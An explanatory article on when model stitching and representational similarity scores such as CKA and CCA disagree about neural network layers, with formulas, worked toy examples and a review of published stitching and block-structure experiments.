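# When model stitching and similarity scores such as CKA and CCA disagree about neural networks

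## What do stitching, CKA and CCA each measure?

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the last list is the network's output, such as a probability for each kind of object that a photograph might show. Training adjusts the layers until the outputs are good, but it doesn't directly constrain the lists in the middle, so two networks that perform equally well may work similarly or quite differently inside. Researchers have two main families of tools for comparing a layer of one network with a layer of the other to find out which is the case.

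Model stitching joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another and tests whether the hybrid still performs its task. Similarity scores, of which the best known are centered kernel alignment (CKA) and canonical correlation analysis (CCA), compare the outputs of two layers and give a single number. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) call the first approach functional similarity, which concerns what a network can do with a layer's output. They call the second representational similarity, which concerns the geometry or statistics of that output.

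Stitching and similarity scores often agree, but two layers can get a low similarity score and still stitch together with almost no loss, or get a high score and stitch badly. Which result to trust depends first on what each measure computes.

### A layer as a matrix

Both networks process the same $n$ inputs, say 10,000 test images. The activations at the chosen layer of the first network form a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows and $p_1$ columns, one row per input and one column per neuron. The second network's layer gives a matrix $Y$ with $n$ rows and $p_2$ columns. These matrices are the two layers' representations. Each row must belong to the same input in both matrices, but the columns need not correspond, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ may differ. The formulas below assume that each column has mean zero, which can be arranged by subtracting the column's mean from its entries.

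Each layer of a convolutional network, a standard design for images, produces a grid of positions with a set of channels at each position. For these networks, one must also choose whether to flatten the grid into one long row per image or treat each position as its own row, with the channels as columns.

Comparing $X$ and $Y$ entry by entry would be useless because the order of the neurons within a layer is arbitrary and depends on the seed, the random starting point of training. Swapping two neurons together with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the function the network computes. Every sensible measure therefore ignores some differences. A change to a representation that doesn't affect a score is called an invariance of that score. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), lists the usual candidates. The narrowest is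 reordering the neurons. Rotations and reflections of the whole cloud of points are a broader group that includes reordering. Invertible linear maps are broader still, since they can also stretch some directions and squash others, as long as they flatten none completely. The last two are shifting all points by a constant and scaling everything by one factor.

Researchers compare the representations of neural networks for several reasons. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) asked whether networks that differ only in their seed learn similar representations, which layers correspond across different architectures, and how much the training data matter. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) described two extremes, a "snowflakes" scenario in which every trained network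 has its own incompatible internal representations and an "Anna Karenina" scenario in which all successful networks end up with roughly the same ones. Other researchers have used the same tools to study the effects of width and depth, to build more varied ensembles, and to compare artificial networks with the visual systems of mice and humans.

### Joining two networks

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in *Understanding Image Representations by Measuring Their Equivariance and Equivalence* (2015). They asked whether two image networks with different parameters differ in substance or only in appearance. They call two representations equivalent if some map turns the first into the second, at least approximately, for every input. Such a map always exists when the first representation preserves everything about the input, so its existence proves little unless the map is simple.

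The procedure begins with two trained networks. The sender supplies the early layers and the receiver supplies the late ones. The experimenter cuts both networks at a chosen layer. Write $R_A$ for the sender's part, from the input up to the cut, and $T_B$ for the receiver's part, from the cut to the output. The experimenter freezes both parts, so that nothing later can alter their weights, and puts a small trainable map $S$, the stitching layer, between them. The stitched network is

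$$F(x) = T_B\big(S(R_A(x))\big).$$

Stitching does not work without $S$. When Lenc and Vedaldi connected one image network directly to another, the hybrid's top prediction was wrong on more than 99% of images, because channel 5 of one network doesn't generally correspond to channel 5 of the other.

The stitching layer is usually affine: it multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant. In a convolutional network it is a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same affine map at every position. It can mix channels but cannot move information between positions. Between two layers of 64 channels, it has 64 × 64 weights and 64 constants, or 4,160 parameters. For transformers, which split an input into tokens (image patches or pieces of words), Bansal and colleagues apply the same linear map to each token. They say the stitched network should have the same architecture as the originals, so that every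 layer but one is identical to a layer of the sender or the receiver.

Next comes training, in which only $S$ changes, and then a test on fresh inputs. There are two common ways to report the result. The stitching penalty is the error of the stitched network minus the error of the intact receiver:

$$\text{penalty} = \mathrm{err}(T_B \circ S \circ R_A) - \mathrm{err}(T_B \circ R_B),$$

where $R_B$ is the receiver's own early part and $\circ$ means that one map follows another, reading from right to left. Relative accuracy is the accuracy of the stitched network divided by that of the intact receiver. If the receiver classifies 95% of test images correctly and the stitched network 92%, the penalty is 3 percentage points and the relative accuracy about 0.97. A penalty of zero means that the sender's early layers serve the receiver as well as its own did. The penalty can also be negative, when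 the sender's layers serve it better.

Researchers keep the stitching layer small because a powerful one could learn to rebuild the receiver's representation from almost anything, and the result would then reflect the stitching layer more than the sender. Bansal and colleagues place their method between two uninformative extremes. Connecting two networks with no map fails even when they are identical except for the order of their neurons, while retraining all of the receiver's late layers can succeed whatever the sender provides. Bansal and colleagues also distinguish stitching from the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a layer's activations to test what it can read from them. Probes do poorly on early layers, where the classes are not yet linearly separable, and they do not test whether one network can use another's representation.

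### Two ways to fit the stitching layer

The experimenter still has to choose what the stitching layer should aim for. In task loss matching, the aim is that the stitched network should do the task well:

$$\min_S \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\Big(T_B\big(S(R_A(x_i))\big),\; y_i\Big).$$

Here $x_i$ is a training input, $y_i$ its correct label, and $\ell$ the loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the label. The training signal passes back from the output through the receiver's frozen layers to $S$. Csiszárik and colleagues also tried replacing $y_i$ with the intact receiver's own output, which trains the stitched network to imitate the receiver instead of solving the task afresh. The results of the two versions correlated very highly.

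Direct matching ignores the task and fits the receiver's activations:

$$\min_M \; \lVert XM - Y \rVert_F .$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so this is ordinary least squares, with $X$ from the sender and $Y$ from the receiver. It has an exact solution, $M = X^{+}Y$, where $X^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $X$, so it doesn't need gradient descent. The experimenter attaches the receiver's late layers only after the fit, to see how well the stitched network performs. Variants restrict $M$ to rotations and reflections, or to matrices of low rank.

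Direct matching penalises every deviation from the receiver's activations by its squared size, even if the late layers don't use it. Task loss matching penalises a deviation only if it changes the output, so the stitching layer may produce activations quite unlike the receiver's own as long as the answers are correct. Lenc and Vedaldi train on the task loss, as do Bansal and colleagues, and "stitching" on its own usually means this version.

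Direct matching is also close to the representational family, because its error can be converted into a similarity score that involves no task. Dividing the leftover squared error by $\lVert Y \rVert_F^2$ and subtracting the result from one gives $R^2$, the share of the receiver's variance that a linear map from the sender can reproduce.

Task loss matching trains the stitching layer by gradient descent, which may not find the best layer in the family. Direct matching doesn't have this weakness. The measured penalty is therefore an upper bound on the best layer's penalty, and a bad stitch can reflect failed optimisation instead of incompatible layers. Csiszárik and colleagues acknowledge this limit and reduce the problem by starting training from the least-squares solution, which gave them more stable results than random starting points.

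### Scores computed from the activations

Linear CKA avoids the problem of matching neurons by comparing inputs. The matrix $XX^{\top}$ has one row and one column per input. Its entry for images $i$ and $j$ is the dot product of their activations, which is large when the layer represents the two images by long vectors that point the same way. $YY^{\top}$ is the corresponding table for the second layer. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, each laid out as one long vector:

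$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^{\top},\, YY^{\top}\rangle}{\lVert XX^{\top}\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^{\top}\rVert_F} = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}.$$

CKA runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the two layers treat the same inputs as similar. The second form is algebraically the same and quicker to compute when there are more inputs than neurons. Each layer can be broken down into principal components, the perpendicular directions that account for its variance in descending order. CKA adds up the squared overlaps between components of $X$ and components of $Y$, each weighted by the product of the two variances, so directions along which the activations vary a lot dominate the score.

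Kornblith and colleagues introduced CKA as a measure for neural networks, but the formula is older. Cristianini and colleagues defined the alignment of two such tables in 2001, and Cortes and colleagues stressed in 2012 that centring them is important. The linear version is the same as the RV coefficient, which Robert and Escoufier described in 1976. Non-linear versions replace the dot product with another measure of how alike two inputs are. Kornblith and colleagues found that these gave similar results to the linear version in most of their experiments.

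CCA is a classical statistical method that looks for what two sets of variables have in common. It picks a weighted combination of the first layer's neurons and a weighted combination of the second layer's, so that the two resulting columns of numbers correlate as strongly as possible. Then it repeats the search, each time requiring the new combinations to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same layer. The $i$-th canonical correlation is

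$$\rho_i = \max_{w_i,\,v_i}\; \mathrm{corr}(Xw_i,\; Yv_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad Xw_i \perp Xw_j,\;\; Yv_i \perp Yv_j \;\;\text{for all } j<i,$$

and the usual summary is the mean over all $p_1$ of them, where $p_1$ is the width of the narrower layer:

$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{1}{p_1}\sum_{i=1}^{p_1}\rho_i .$$

The mean CCA correlation rises with any linear information that the layers share, and a direction that accounts for a thousandth of the variance counts as much as one that accounts for half. CCA also needs plenty of data. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any score that is invariant to invertible linear maps, as CCA is, becomes uninformative once the layers have at least as many neurons as there are inputs, because all full-rank representations then get the same value.

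Two variants are designed to keep minor directions from dominating the mean. SVCCA (Raghu et al., 2017) first discards the smallest principal components of each layer, usually keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance, and then applies CCA. PWCCA (Morcos et al., 2018) keeps all the canonical correlations but takes a weighted mean, giving more weight to directions that account for more of the first layer's activations.

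The orthogonal Procrustes distance lays one cloud of points over the other. It allows any rotation or reflection $Q$ of the first layer and measures what remains:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{Q^{\top}Q = I} \lVert XQ - Y\rVert_F = \sqrt{\lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y\rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_*}.$$

The nuclear norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. A small distance means that the layers are similar, in the sense that their two point clouds have nearly the same shape, point for point. The minimisation is the same as in direct matching, except that $M$ is restricted to rotations and reflections. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) first centre both matrices and divide each by its Frobenius norm, so the distance lies between 0 and $\sqrt{2}$. Some papers, including theirs, report the squared distance,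 so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

A toy example shows how much the scores can differ on the same data. A layer of two neurons responds to four inputs with the activations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). A second layer is a copy in which the second neuron's activations are ten times as large. The mean canonical correlation is exactly 1 because each neuron correlates perfectly with its copy. Linear CKA is about 0.71, and the normalised Procrustes distance is about 0.67, roughly halfway along its range.

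### When is a score low?

Neither kind of disagreement is well defined without a threshold for a low score, and CKA has no agreed threshold. Bansal and colleagues point out that the difference between a CKA of 0.9 and one of 0.8 is hard to interpret. A stitching penalty is in the units of the task, so a reader can at least judge whether losing 3 points of accuracy is a lot. Klabunde and colleagues advise against interpreting scores without context, and hold that one cannot generally expect functional and representational measures to correlate.

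The most workable substitute for a threshold is a baseline. Ding and colleagues measure the distance between networks trained from different seeds, and count a difference as detectable only if it exceeds that distance. This is sensible, but what counts as low then depends on the architecture, the layer and the data, so the same CKA may be ordinary for one pair of layers and unusually low for another. The baseline also assumes that different seeds yield essentially the same representation, which is one of the things people use these measures to test.

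### Practical differences

The choice of measure depends partly on how much computation each one needs. Stitching requires a separate training run for every pair of layers, so comparing all layers of two ten-layer networks takes 100 runs in one direction and 200 in both. CKA and CCA need only the recorded activations and matrix arithmetic. Stitching can also succeed in one direction and fail in the other, whereas CKA gives one number for the pair and cannot show which layer is better.

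| Measure | Needs labels? | Symmetric? | Units | Cost | Changes that leave it as it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching, task loss matching | Yes, or the receiver's outputs | No | Those of the task, e.g. points of error | One training run per pair of layers | Any invertible affine mixing of the sender's channels |
| Stitching, direct matching | Only to measure accuracy afterwards | No | Those of the task | One least-squares fit, then a test run | The same, if the map is an unrestricted affine one |
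| Linear CKA | No | Yes | None; 0 to 1 | Matrix products only | Rotation, reflection, shift, uniform scaling |
| Mean CCA | No | Yes | None; 0 to 1 | A matrix decomposition; more inputs than neurons | Any invertible affine map of either layer |
| SVCCA | No | Yes | None; 0 to 1 | As CCA, plus principal components | Rotation, reflection, shift, uniform scaling |
| PWCCA | No | No | None; 0 to 1 | As CCA | Reordering of neurons, shift, uniform scaling |
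| Procrustes distance | No | Yes | A distance; 0 to √2 after normalising | A matrix decomposition | Rotation, reflection; after centring and normalising, also shift and uniform scaling |

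## Why can the two kinds of measure disagree?

A similarity score and a stitched network can give opposite results for the same pair of layers even when both calculations are correct. Four small examples with invented features show how. Because the features are invented, we can compute the scores in a few lines of arithmetic and work out in advance what a stitching layer could achieve.

In the first three examples, all features have mean zero and are uncorrelated, and there are enough inputs to make chance correlations negligible. One can then compute linear CKA from covariances, as Bansal and colleagues do. The numerator is the sum of the squared covariances between the two layers' features, and each norm in the denominator is the square root of the sum of one layer's squared variances.

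### A thousand useless features

A small layer has ten features of variance 1. A large layer has the same ten plus 1,000 features of independent noise, also of variance 1. The covariance matrix between the layers contains ten ones and is zero elsewhere, so the numerator is 10:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{10}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{1010}} = \sqrt{\frac{10}{1010}} \approx 0.10.$$

By this score, the layers have little in common, yet the large layer can be stitched perfectly into the small layer's network. The stitching layer is a matrix with 1,010 rows and 10 columns, which copies the ten useful features and gives the noise a weight of zero. The small network's late layers then receive exactly the activations that its own early layers would have produced. Stitching also works in the opposite direction if the large network's late layers don't use the noise, since the stitching layer can fill the 1,000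 extra channels with zeros.

CKA is low because every dot product between two inputs in the large layer is a sum over 1,010 features, nearly all of them noise. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows analytically that, as the noise grows, the CKA between otherwise identical representations falls to at most about $\sqrt{k/P}$, where $k$ is the number of dimensions the original representation occupies and $P$ is the number of inputs. For ten dimensions and 10,000 inputs, this bound is about 0.03.

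Mean CCA, however, is 1, because each of the small layer's ten features has a perfect match in the large layer and the mean is taken over the narrower layer only. So CKA disagrees here with CCA as well as with stitching.

### One stretched feature

The toy example in the previous section had two features in one layer and a copy in the other, with one feature stretched tenfold. The variances are 1 and 1 in the first layer and 1 and 100 in the second, and the covariances between matching features are 1 and 10:

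$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1^2 + 10^2}{\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{1^2+100^2}} = \frac{101}{141.4} \approx 0.71.$$

Mean CCA is 1, and the stitch is perfect because the stitching layer only has to divide one feature by ten. With two features, CKA cannot drop below $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.707, no matter how large the stretch. In wider layers it can drop much further. Stretching one of 100 features tenfold gives a CKA of 0.20.

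One can stretch a neuron's activations in a real network without changing the network's outputs. Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten makes its activations ten times as large, and dividing its outgoing weights by ten cancels the change. Copying a neuron has a similar effect. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) describes a network with many copies of one feature, which split the original's outgoing weights among them. A hundred copies change the dot products between inputs' activations exactly as a tenfold stretch does.

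Yamins and Nayebi use such copies to prove that when two networks' layers match perfectly under a linear map, their similarity score need not be close to 1. The score they use is representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience that correlates two tables of similarities between inputs. RSA is closely related to CKA, and Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) note in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* that the two are equivalent once RSA includes an extra centring step.

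Stretching one feature can change a CKA score, and Kornblith and colleagues don't consider this a fault. Gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the activations vary most, and networks trained from different seeds develop similar large principal components. Distances between inputs depend mainly on those components, and some image-processing methods, such as style transfer, rely on these distances. A score that ignored all stretching would rate two networks that share only their large components the same as two that share only their small ones. This is a good reason to take variance into account when comparing networks as training leaves them, but variance still doesn't measure what the late layers use.

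### A small feature that carries the label

Suppose the task is to tell two equally common classes apart. A full layer has nine features of variance 1 that together carry no information about the class. Its tenth feature is 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, so its variance is 0.01. A reduced layer has only the first nine features.

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{9}{\sqrt{9}\,\sqrt{9 + 0.01^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{9}{9.0001}} \approx 0.99999.$$

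The full network's late layers can classify every input correctly from the sign of the tenth feature. But if the reduced layer is the sender, the stitching layer receives only nine features, all unrelated to the class. No map, linear or otherwise, can recover the label from them, so the stitched network performs at chance, 50%, and the stitching penalty is 50 percentage points.

The value of mean CCA depends on the divisor. Nine canonical correlations equal 1, and the reduced layer has nothing left to correlate with the tenth feature. Kornblith and colleagues divide by the width of the narrower layer, as do Kang and colleagues for the squared correlations, which gives 9/9 = 1. The formula in Ding and colleagues divides by the width of whichever layer comes first, which gives 0.9 with the full layer first and 1 with the reduced layer first. Even 0.9 gives little warning that the missing feature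 matters, because the score would be the same if one of the nine unimportant features were missing instead.

Trained networks are rarely this extreme, but in them too, the directions with the most variance are not always the most useful for the task. Csiszárik and colleagues forced the stitching layer of a ten-layer convolutional network through a bottleneck of 4, 8 or 16 dimensions. They compared the best least-squares fit, which keeps the directions that explain most variance, with a bottleneck trained on the task loss. At the same number of dimensions, the task-trained bottleneck gave clearly better accuracy. They concluded that the magnitude of a principal component does not correspond directly to the information it carries. This is also a problem for SVCCA, which discards the small components before comparing representations.

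### Shuffled positions

The fourth example rearranges the grid of positions in a convolutional layer's activations in the same way for every image, so that what was in the top left corner might now be near the middle. If each image's grid is flattened into a row of a matrix, this only reorders the columns. Suppose that two images have the activations (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1, 0, 2) at four positions. Their dot product is 10. Swapping the first and last positions gives (4, 2, 3, 1) and (2, 1, 0, 0), and the dot product is still 10. The same holds for every pair of images, so CKA between the original and the shuffled layer is exactly 1.

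A 1×1 convolution cannot undo the shuffle, because it moves nothing between positions. The receiver's later convolutions detect patterns among neighbouring positions, and the shuffle has changed which positions are neighbours. Bansal and colleagues use this example to argue that rotations and reflections, which include every such reordering, may be the wrong set of changes for a score to ignore, because shuffling the pixels destroys the image's spatial structure.

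Both results depend on choices the experimenter makes. An unrestricted linear stitching layer could undo the shuffle, but for 64 channels on an 8×8 grid it would need 4,096 × 4,096 weights, almost 17 million, while the 1×1 convolution has 4,096. CKA would also change if one treated each position as a separate row, as Csiszárik and colleagues do when they fit a stitching layer by least squares. It would then compare each position's original contents with whatever the shuffle had put there. If the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and each channel's original and shuffled values have a correlation of $r$, CKA becomes $r^2$, so a correlation of 0.5 would lower it to 0.25.

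The table gives the scores for all four pairs, with mean CCA divided by the narrower width and the Procrustes distance normalised to lie between 0 and √2.

| Pair of layers | Linear CKA | Mean CCA | Procrustes distance | Stitching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten features; the same plus 1,000 of noise | 0.10 | 1 | 1.34 | No loss, if the late layers ignore the noise |
| Two features; the same with one stretched tenfold | 0.71 | 1 | 0.67 | No loss in either direction |
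| Nine features; the same plus a small one with the label | 0.99999 | 1 | 0.03 | Chance when the nine-feature layer is the sender |
| A grid of activations; the same grid shuffled, both flattened | 1 | 1 | 0 | A 1×1 convolution cannot restore the positions |

### How much each direction counts

CKA and CCA are built from the same ingredients. Write $u_i$ for the principal directions of the first layer, each a unit vector with one entry per input, and $\lambda_i$ for the corresponding eigenvalues of $XX^{\top}$, which are proportional to the variances. Let $w_j$ and $\mu_j$ be the same quantities for the second layer. The overlap between two directions is $M_{ij} = \langle u_i, w_j\rangle^2$. With $p_1$ as the narrower width, the mean squared canonical correlation and linear CKA are

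$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p_1}\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}, \qquad \mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,M_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}.$$

Apart from normalisation, the formulas for linear CKA and CCA differ only in their eigenvalue weights, and neither includes anything about the receiver. In task loss matching, a direction matters to the extent that losing it would make the receiver's answers worse. Such a direction may have a lot of variance or, like the small label feature, hardly any.

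Ding and colleagues isolate the effect of size by considering two layers that share all their singular vectors and differ only in their singular values (the square roots of the eigenvalues above). Call the values $a_i$ in one layer and $b_i$ in the other. Before normalisation, the three measures reduce to

$$d^2_{\mathrm{Procrustes}} = \sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2, \qquad \mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_i a_i^2 b_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^4}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^4}}, \qquad \rho_i = 1 \text{ for all } i.$$

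CCA finds no difference if none of the values is zero. CKA involves fourth powers, so the largest values dominate it. If the values are 10, 3 and 1 in one layer and 10, 1 and 3 in the other, two of the three directions differ by a factor of three, yet CKA is 10,018/10,082, or 0.994. The normalised Procrustes distance is 0.27, about a fifth of its maximum.

Ding and colleagues suggest that this is why CKA can miss meaningful changes in directions with moderate variance. They also suggest that CCA has the opposite problem, because it may give too much weight to unimportant components, where different seeds add most of their noise. Procrustes lies between the two, but it still depends on size. Its distance for the label example is only 0.03, although the affected feature is the only one the task needs.

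CKA and CCA can also be described in terms of what a linear readout can decode from each layer, which brings them closer to stitching. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) assign a target number to every input and fit the best linear readout to predict it from each layer's activations, subject to a penalty. They take the dot product of the two layers' predictions and average it over random targets that are uncorrelated between inputs and have equal variance. The normalised average is exactly linear CKA if the penalty is on the size of the readout's weights, and the mean squared canonical correlation if the penalty is on the size of its output.

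CKA neglects small features because of the penalty on weights. A readout needs large weights to get a strong signal from a feature with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the penalty discourages them. The two kinds of measure can also disagree because CKA and CCA average agreement over all possible targets, most of which nobody would want to predict, while an ordinary stitching experiment tests a single task. Harvey and colleagues point out that one could also compute their measure for one chosen target, which may suit a researcher with a specific hypothesis.

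Networks can compute the same function with many different internal geometries. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studies this in networks without non-linear activation functions, following random walks through the weights that leave the function unchanged. It reports that RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably along the walk when nothing constrained the internal representation. The scores were stable when either the weights or the activations had to be as small as possible, because each requirement forces a unique geometry. But the two geometries differ, so comparing networks across the two requirements gave imperfect similarity even when they computed the same function.

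Yamins and Nayebi are more optimistic about getting the measures to agree. They show that the disagreement comes from scaling, copies and redundant features, and propose to remove these first and give each remaining feature equal weight. A perfect linear match at two adjacent layers then guarantees an RSA score of 1, under assumptions that include a network with no redundant parts and a task hard enough to need all of its features. Ordinary trained networks may have plenty of redundancy, so this work is more useful as an explanation of the disagreement than as a ready-made fix.

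### Which network is the sender

The label example also shows why stitching can succeed in one direction and fail in the other. A map can drop one of ten features to produce nine, but no map can recover the missing label from those nine.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, use the input and output of a single layer as a more general example. The layer itself maps the input to the output, but recovering the input from the output may be impossible because many layers discard information. They conclude that one successful stitch establishes only a one-way relation, and that functional similarity requires good stitches in both directions. They propose the lower of the two relative accuracies as a score.

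A symmetric score can hide a failure in one direction completely. Suppose that network A relies on ten features and network B on ten others, independent of A's, all of variance 1. Add copies of B's ten features to A's layer, multiplied by a factor $s$, and let A's late layers ignore them. A's outputs do not change at all, but

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{10s^2}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10+10s^4}} = \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{1+s^4}}.$$

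This is 0 without the copies, 0.71 for $s=1$ and 0.994 for $s=3$. The stitch is now perfect with A as the sender, because it can pick out the features B needs. It fails with B as the sender, because B still has none of the features that A's late layers use.

The same approach works in non-linear networks. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) proves that adding enough neurons to a network can push its similarity to a reference network towards 1, even if the two networks compute entirely different functions. The construction adds groups of neurons whose effects on the output cancel, then duplicates and scales them until they dominate the geometry. The result holds generically when the number of test inputs is at most one more than the number of input dimensions, which is easy to satisfy with images. The proof shows that such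 networks are possible, but gives no reason to think that training produces them.

### Is it a merit to ignore useless features?

Bansal and colleagues use the thousand noise features as an argument for stitching. They say that adding random coordinates to a representation does not meaningfully change it, so a good measure should give the same score with or without them. The CKA score does change, because CKA does not distinguish learned features from spurious ones. A stitching layer can discard the spurious ones.

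This is hard to dispute if the extra features really are noise, but whether a feature is useless depends on the task. Suppose that the ten features describe the animal in a photograph and the other 1,000 describe the background. The two layers stitch perfectly if the task is to name the animal, but the layer with ten features can't replace the other if the task is to identify where the photograph was taken. CKA is about 0.10 for both tasks, since the activations are the same. Bansal and colleagues accept this dependence on the task as a drawback of their method, but reply that networks tend to learn similar representations for a variety of natural tasks.

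That reply is empirical and doesn't settle what "similar" should mean. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) discusses networks that can be compatible under stitching even though they use different visual cues for the same task, and endorses the view that high similarity is misleading in such cases. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) likewise argues that a purely functional notion of similarity has serious drawbacks. There is good reason to ignore the background features when asking whether one layer can replace another for a given job, but not when asking whether two networks have learned the same things.

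The choice of task offers some control over this. Almudévar and Ortega prove that if two representations carry the same information about a detailed task, they also do so for any coarser task derived from it. If the late layers and stitching layers are powerful enough to use all the information, two layers that are interchangeable for naming dog breeds are also interchangeable for telling small breeds from large ones, but the reverse does not follow. The most demanding task is to reconstruct the input. Their framework, which concerns information and not geometry, defines two representations as similar if they pass that test in both directions. Similarity in this sense is sufficient for stitching on every task computed from the input.

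## Do layers that CKA or CCA calls different still stitch?

Layers of trained networks often stitch well despite a low CKA, as the invented examples suggest they should. In image networks, stitching such layers usually lowers accuracy by a few percentage points or less. However, researchers have rarely taken both measurements on the same pair of networks, and one of the most extreme contrasts comes from comparing one paper's stitching results with another paper's CKA. There is even less evidence about CCA.

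### Training with and without labels

Bansal and colleagues provide the clearest case. They trained two copies of ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network with shortcuts that add the input of each block of layers to its output, on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained one copy on labelled images in the usual way and the other with SimCLR, a self-supervised method that trains a network to represent two altered versions of the same photograph alike. For the SimCLR copy, they used labels only at the end, to fit a linear classifier on top.

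The stitching layer was a 1×1 convolution between blocks, with each channel rescaled before and after it. The rescaling makes training easier but doesn't let the layer represent anything new. CKA between the two networks ranged from 0.35 to 0.9, depending on the layer, but the stitching penalty was never more than 3 percentage points. Stitching worked with either network supplying the early layers.

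Two supervised networks with different seeds had higher CKA than the pair trained with different methods, but the stitching penalties for the two pairs were in the same range. According to CKA, changing the training method altered the representation more than changing the seed did, while stitching showed no clear difference between the two changes.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that the SimCLR network differs from the supervised one mainly in directions that don't matter for classification. This is plausible, since the noise features in the previous section had the same effect, but the experiment doesn't identify those directions. A loss of 3 points also isn't trivial on CIFAR-10, because a network that gets 5% of the test images wrong would then make 60% more mistakes, although only the worst layer lost that much.

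The same group stitched larger networks trained on ImageNet, a much bigger set of photographs. The senders were ResNet-50s trained with three self-supervised methods (SimCLR, SwAV and DINO), and the receiver was a supervised ResNet-50. All three senders stitched at every layer, with a penalty of at most 5 points. The paper's summary table puts this limit next to the CKA range of 0.35 to 0.9, but that range comes from the CIFAR-10 pair, not from these networks. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) extended the stitching result to large vision models that differ in training data, in objective, and in whether they learned from text as well as images. It found that they stitch reliably if the stitching layer is trained appropriately.

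### Two seeds and a CKA near zero

According to the same summary table, CKA can be 0 for networks that differ only in their seed, even though stitching them gives a network that performs at most 3 points worse. The evidence for the stitching result is broad. Bansal and colleagues trained two networks from different seeds for each of six designs: a ResNet-18, versions of it with half and double the width, a ResNet-164, a five-layer convolutional network and a vision transformer. At every layer they tried, the stitched network's error was close to that of the originals. Widening the stitching convolution from 1×1 to as much as 9×9 made little difference to the ResNet-18 results, so a 1×1 convolution was enough.

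They call this property stitching connectivity. They conjecture that it holds for almost all pairs of networks trained with the same recipe, even if each network is trained on its own sample of images.

The CKA half of the claim comes from *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020), which Bansal and colleagues cite in a footnote. Nguyen and colleagues computed CKA between all pairs of layers in ResNets of many depths and widths. Very deep or very wide networks contained a long run of consecutive layers that were all highly similar to one another, which the paper calls a block structure. Between networks trained from different seeds, layers inside the block were highly dissimilar, while layers outside it still had some similarity.

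A ResNet-38 of ordinary width had no such block, and its CKA values across seeds closely resembled those within a single network. The block appears when a network is large relative to its training data, and smaller networks developed one when trained on fewer images. Near-zero CKA between seeds therefore occurs in some oversized networks, but not in general.

Neither paper reports both stitching and CKA results for the same pair of networks with a block. Bansal and colleagues stitched two ResNet-164s but published CKA only for versions of ResNet-18. Nguyen and colleagues included ResNet-164 in their CKA study but did no stitching. Both groups used CIFAR-10, but they trained their own networks with different schedules, and the size and position of the block vary from seed to seed. The stitched ResNet-164s probably had some layers with very low CKA, since the block appeared in every training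 run of the deep network that Nguyen and colleagues examined. Computing CKA for the stitched pair would have shown whether they did.

The block structure arises because the first principal component accounts for most of the variance in the layers inside the block. CKA between two networks' layers there depends almost entirely on whether their first components agree, which makes the inference more convincing.

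A follow-up, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022), traced this component to a small group of images with unusually large activations. These images had blue backgrounds for one ResNet-164 and white backgrounds for another. Plain blue images strongly activated the first network but not the second, and plain white images did the reverse. Leaving the most dominant 10% of images out of the evaluation removed the block in all three networks tested, and in one of them leaving out 1% was enough.

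A small calculation shows how much damage a single component can do to the score. Suppose that two layers share 50 uncorrelated features of variance 1, and that each also has one feature of variance 100 that is unrelated to anything in the other layer. The extra feature accounts for two thirds of each layer's variance, and

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{50}{50 + 100^2} \approx 0.005.$$

Mean CCA is 50/51, or 0.98. If the late layers make no use of the extra feature, the two networks stitch perfectly.

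Real networks seem to make little use of the dominant component. Nguyen and colleagues devised a training penalty that suppresses it, which eliminated the block structure without making the network generalise worse. Their earlier paper also found that deleting layers from the middle of a network with block structure barely changed its accuracy. This is weaker evidence, because it shows that some layers are redundant but not that the dominant component is.

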